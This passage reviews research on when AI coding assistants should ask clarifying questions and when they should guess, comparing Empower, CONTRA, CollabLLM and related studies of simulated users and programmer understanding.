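An assistant that reaches an open choice could also ask the person about it. Ellis and colleagues avoid questions because they interrupt the person, and they don't compare their assistant with one that asks. In an editor, stopping works a little like a question, because the person answers by typing the next few words. An explicit question is more useful when the assistant is about to write a long passage that depends on the answer.

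Asking a question can also help when the assistant is fairly confident. For the sorting line, the assistant gives the first goal a probability of 0.9. Under the payoffs used earlier, a right guess adds 1, a wrong guess subtracts 1 and a question subtracts 0.1, so guessing is worth 0.8 on average and asking is worth 0.9. Empower would still write the line, because its decision is based on how predictable a choice is and not on how much depends on it.

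*CONTRA* (2026) selects questions by their consequences. It helps coding agents look for choices that would change what the program does, partly by running the code, and then decides which of them the user still needs to settle. The wording of a comment, however unpredictable, would not call for a question, but the sorting order might. The method improved F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, in four coding agents. The paper leaves the method's effect on developers' effort over longer sessions for future work.

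Other researchers also use simulated conversations. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) tests whether coding assistants can adapt to a user's ambiguous requests across sessions, with a language model playing the user. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues use simulated conversations to estimate how much a reply contributes in the long run, and train the model on that estimate instead of on the next turn alone. This is closer to an assistance game than Empower is, because the training can reward a reply for what it helps the person achieve later.

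A programmer may also need to understand the code later, without the assistant. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Its participants worked with an assistant that edited their code directly and with one that only gave advice in a chat, and later had to extend a program they had submitted. Ellis and colleagues did not include such a task. People who make the important choices themselves might find the program easier to extend, and a follow-up task would show whether Empower has that benefit.
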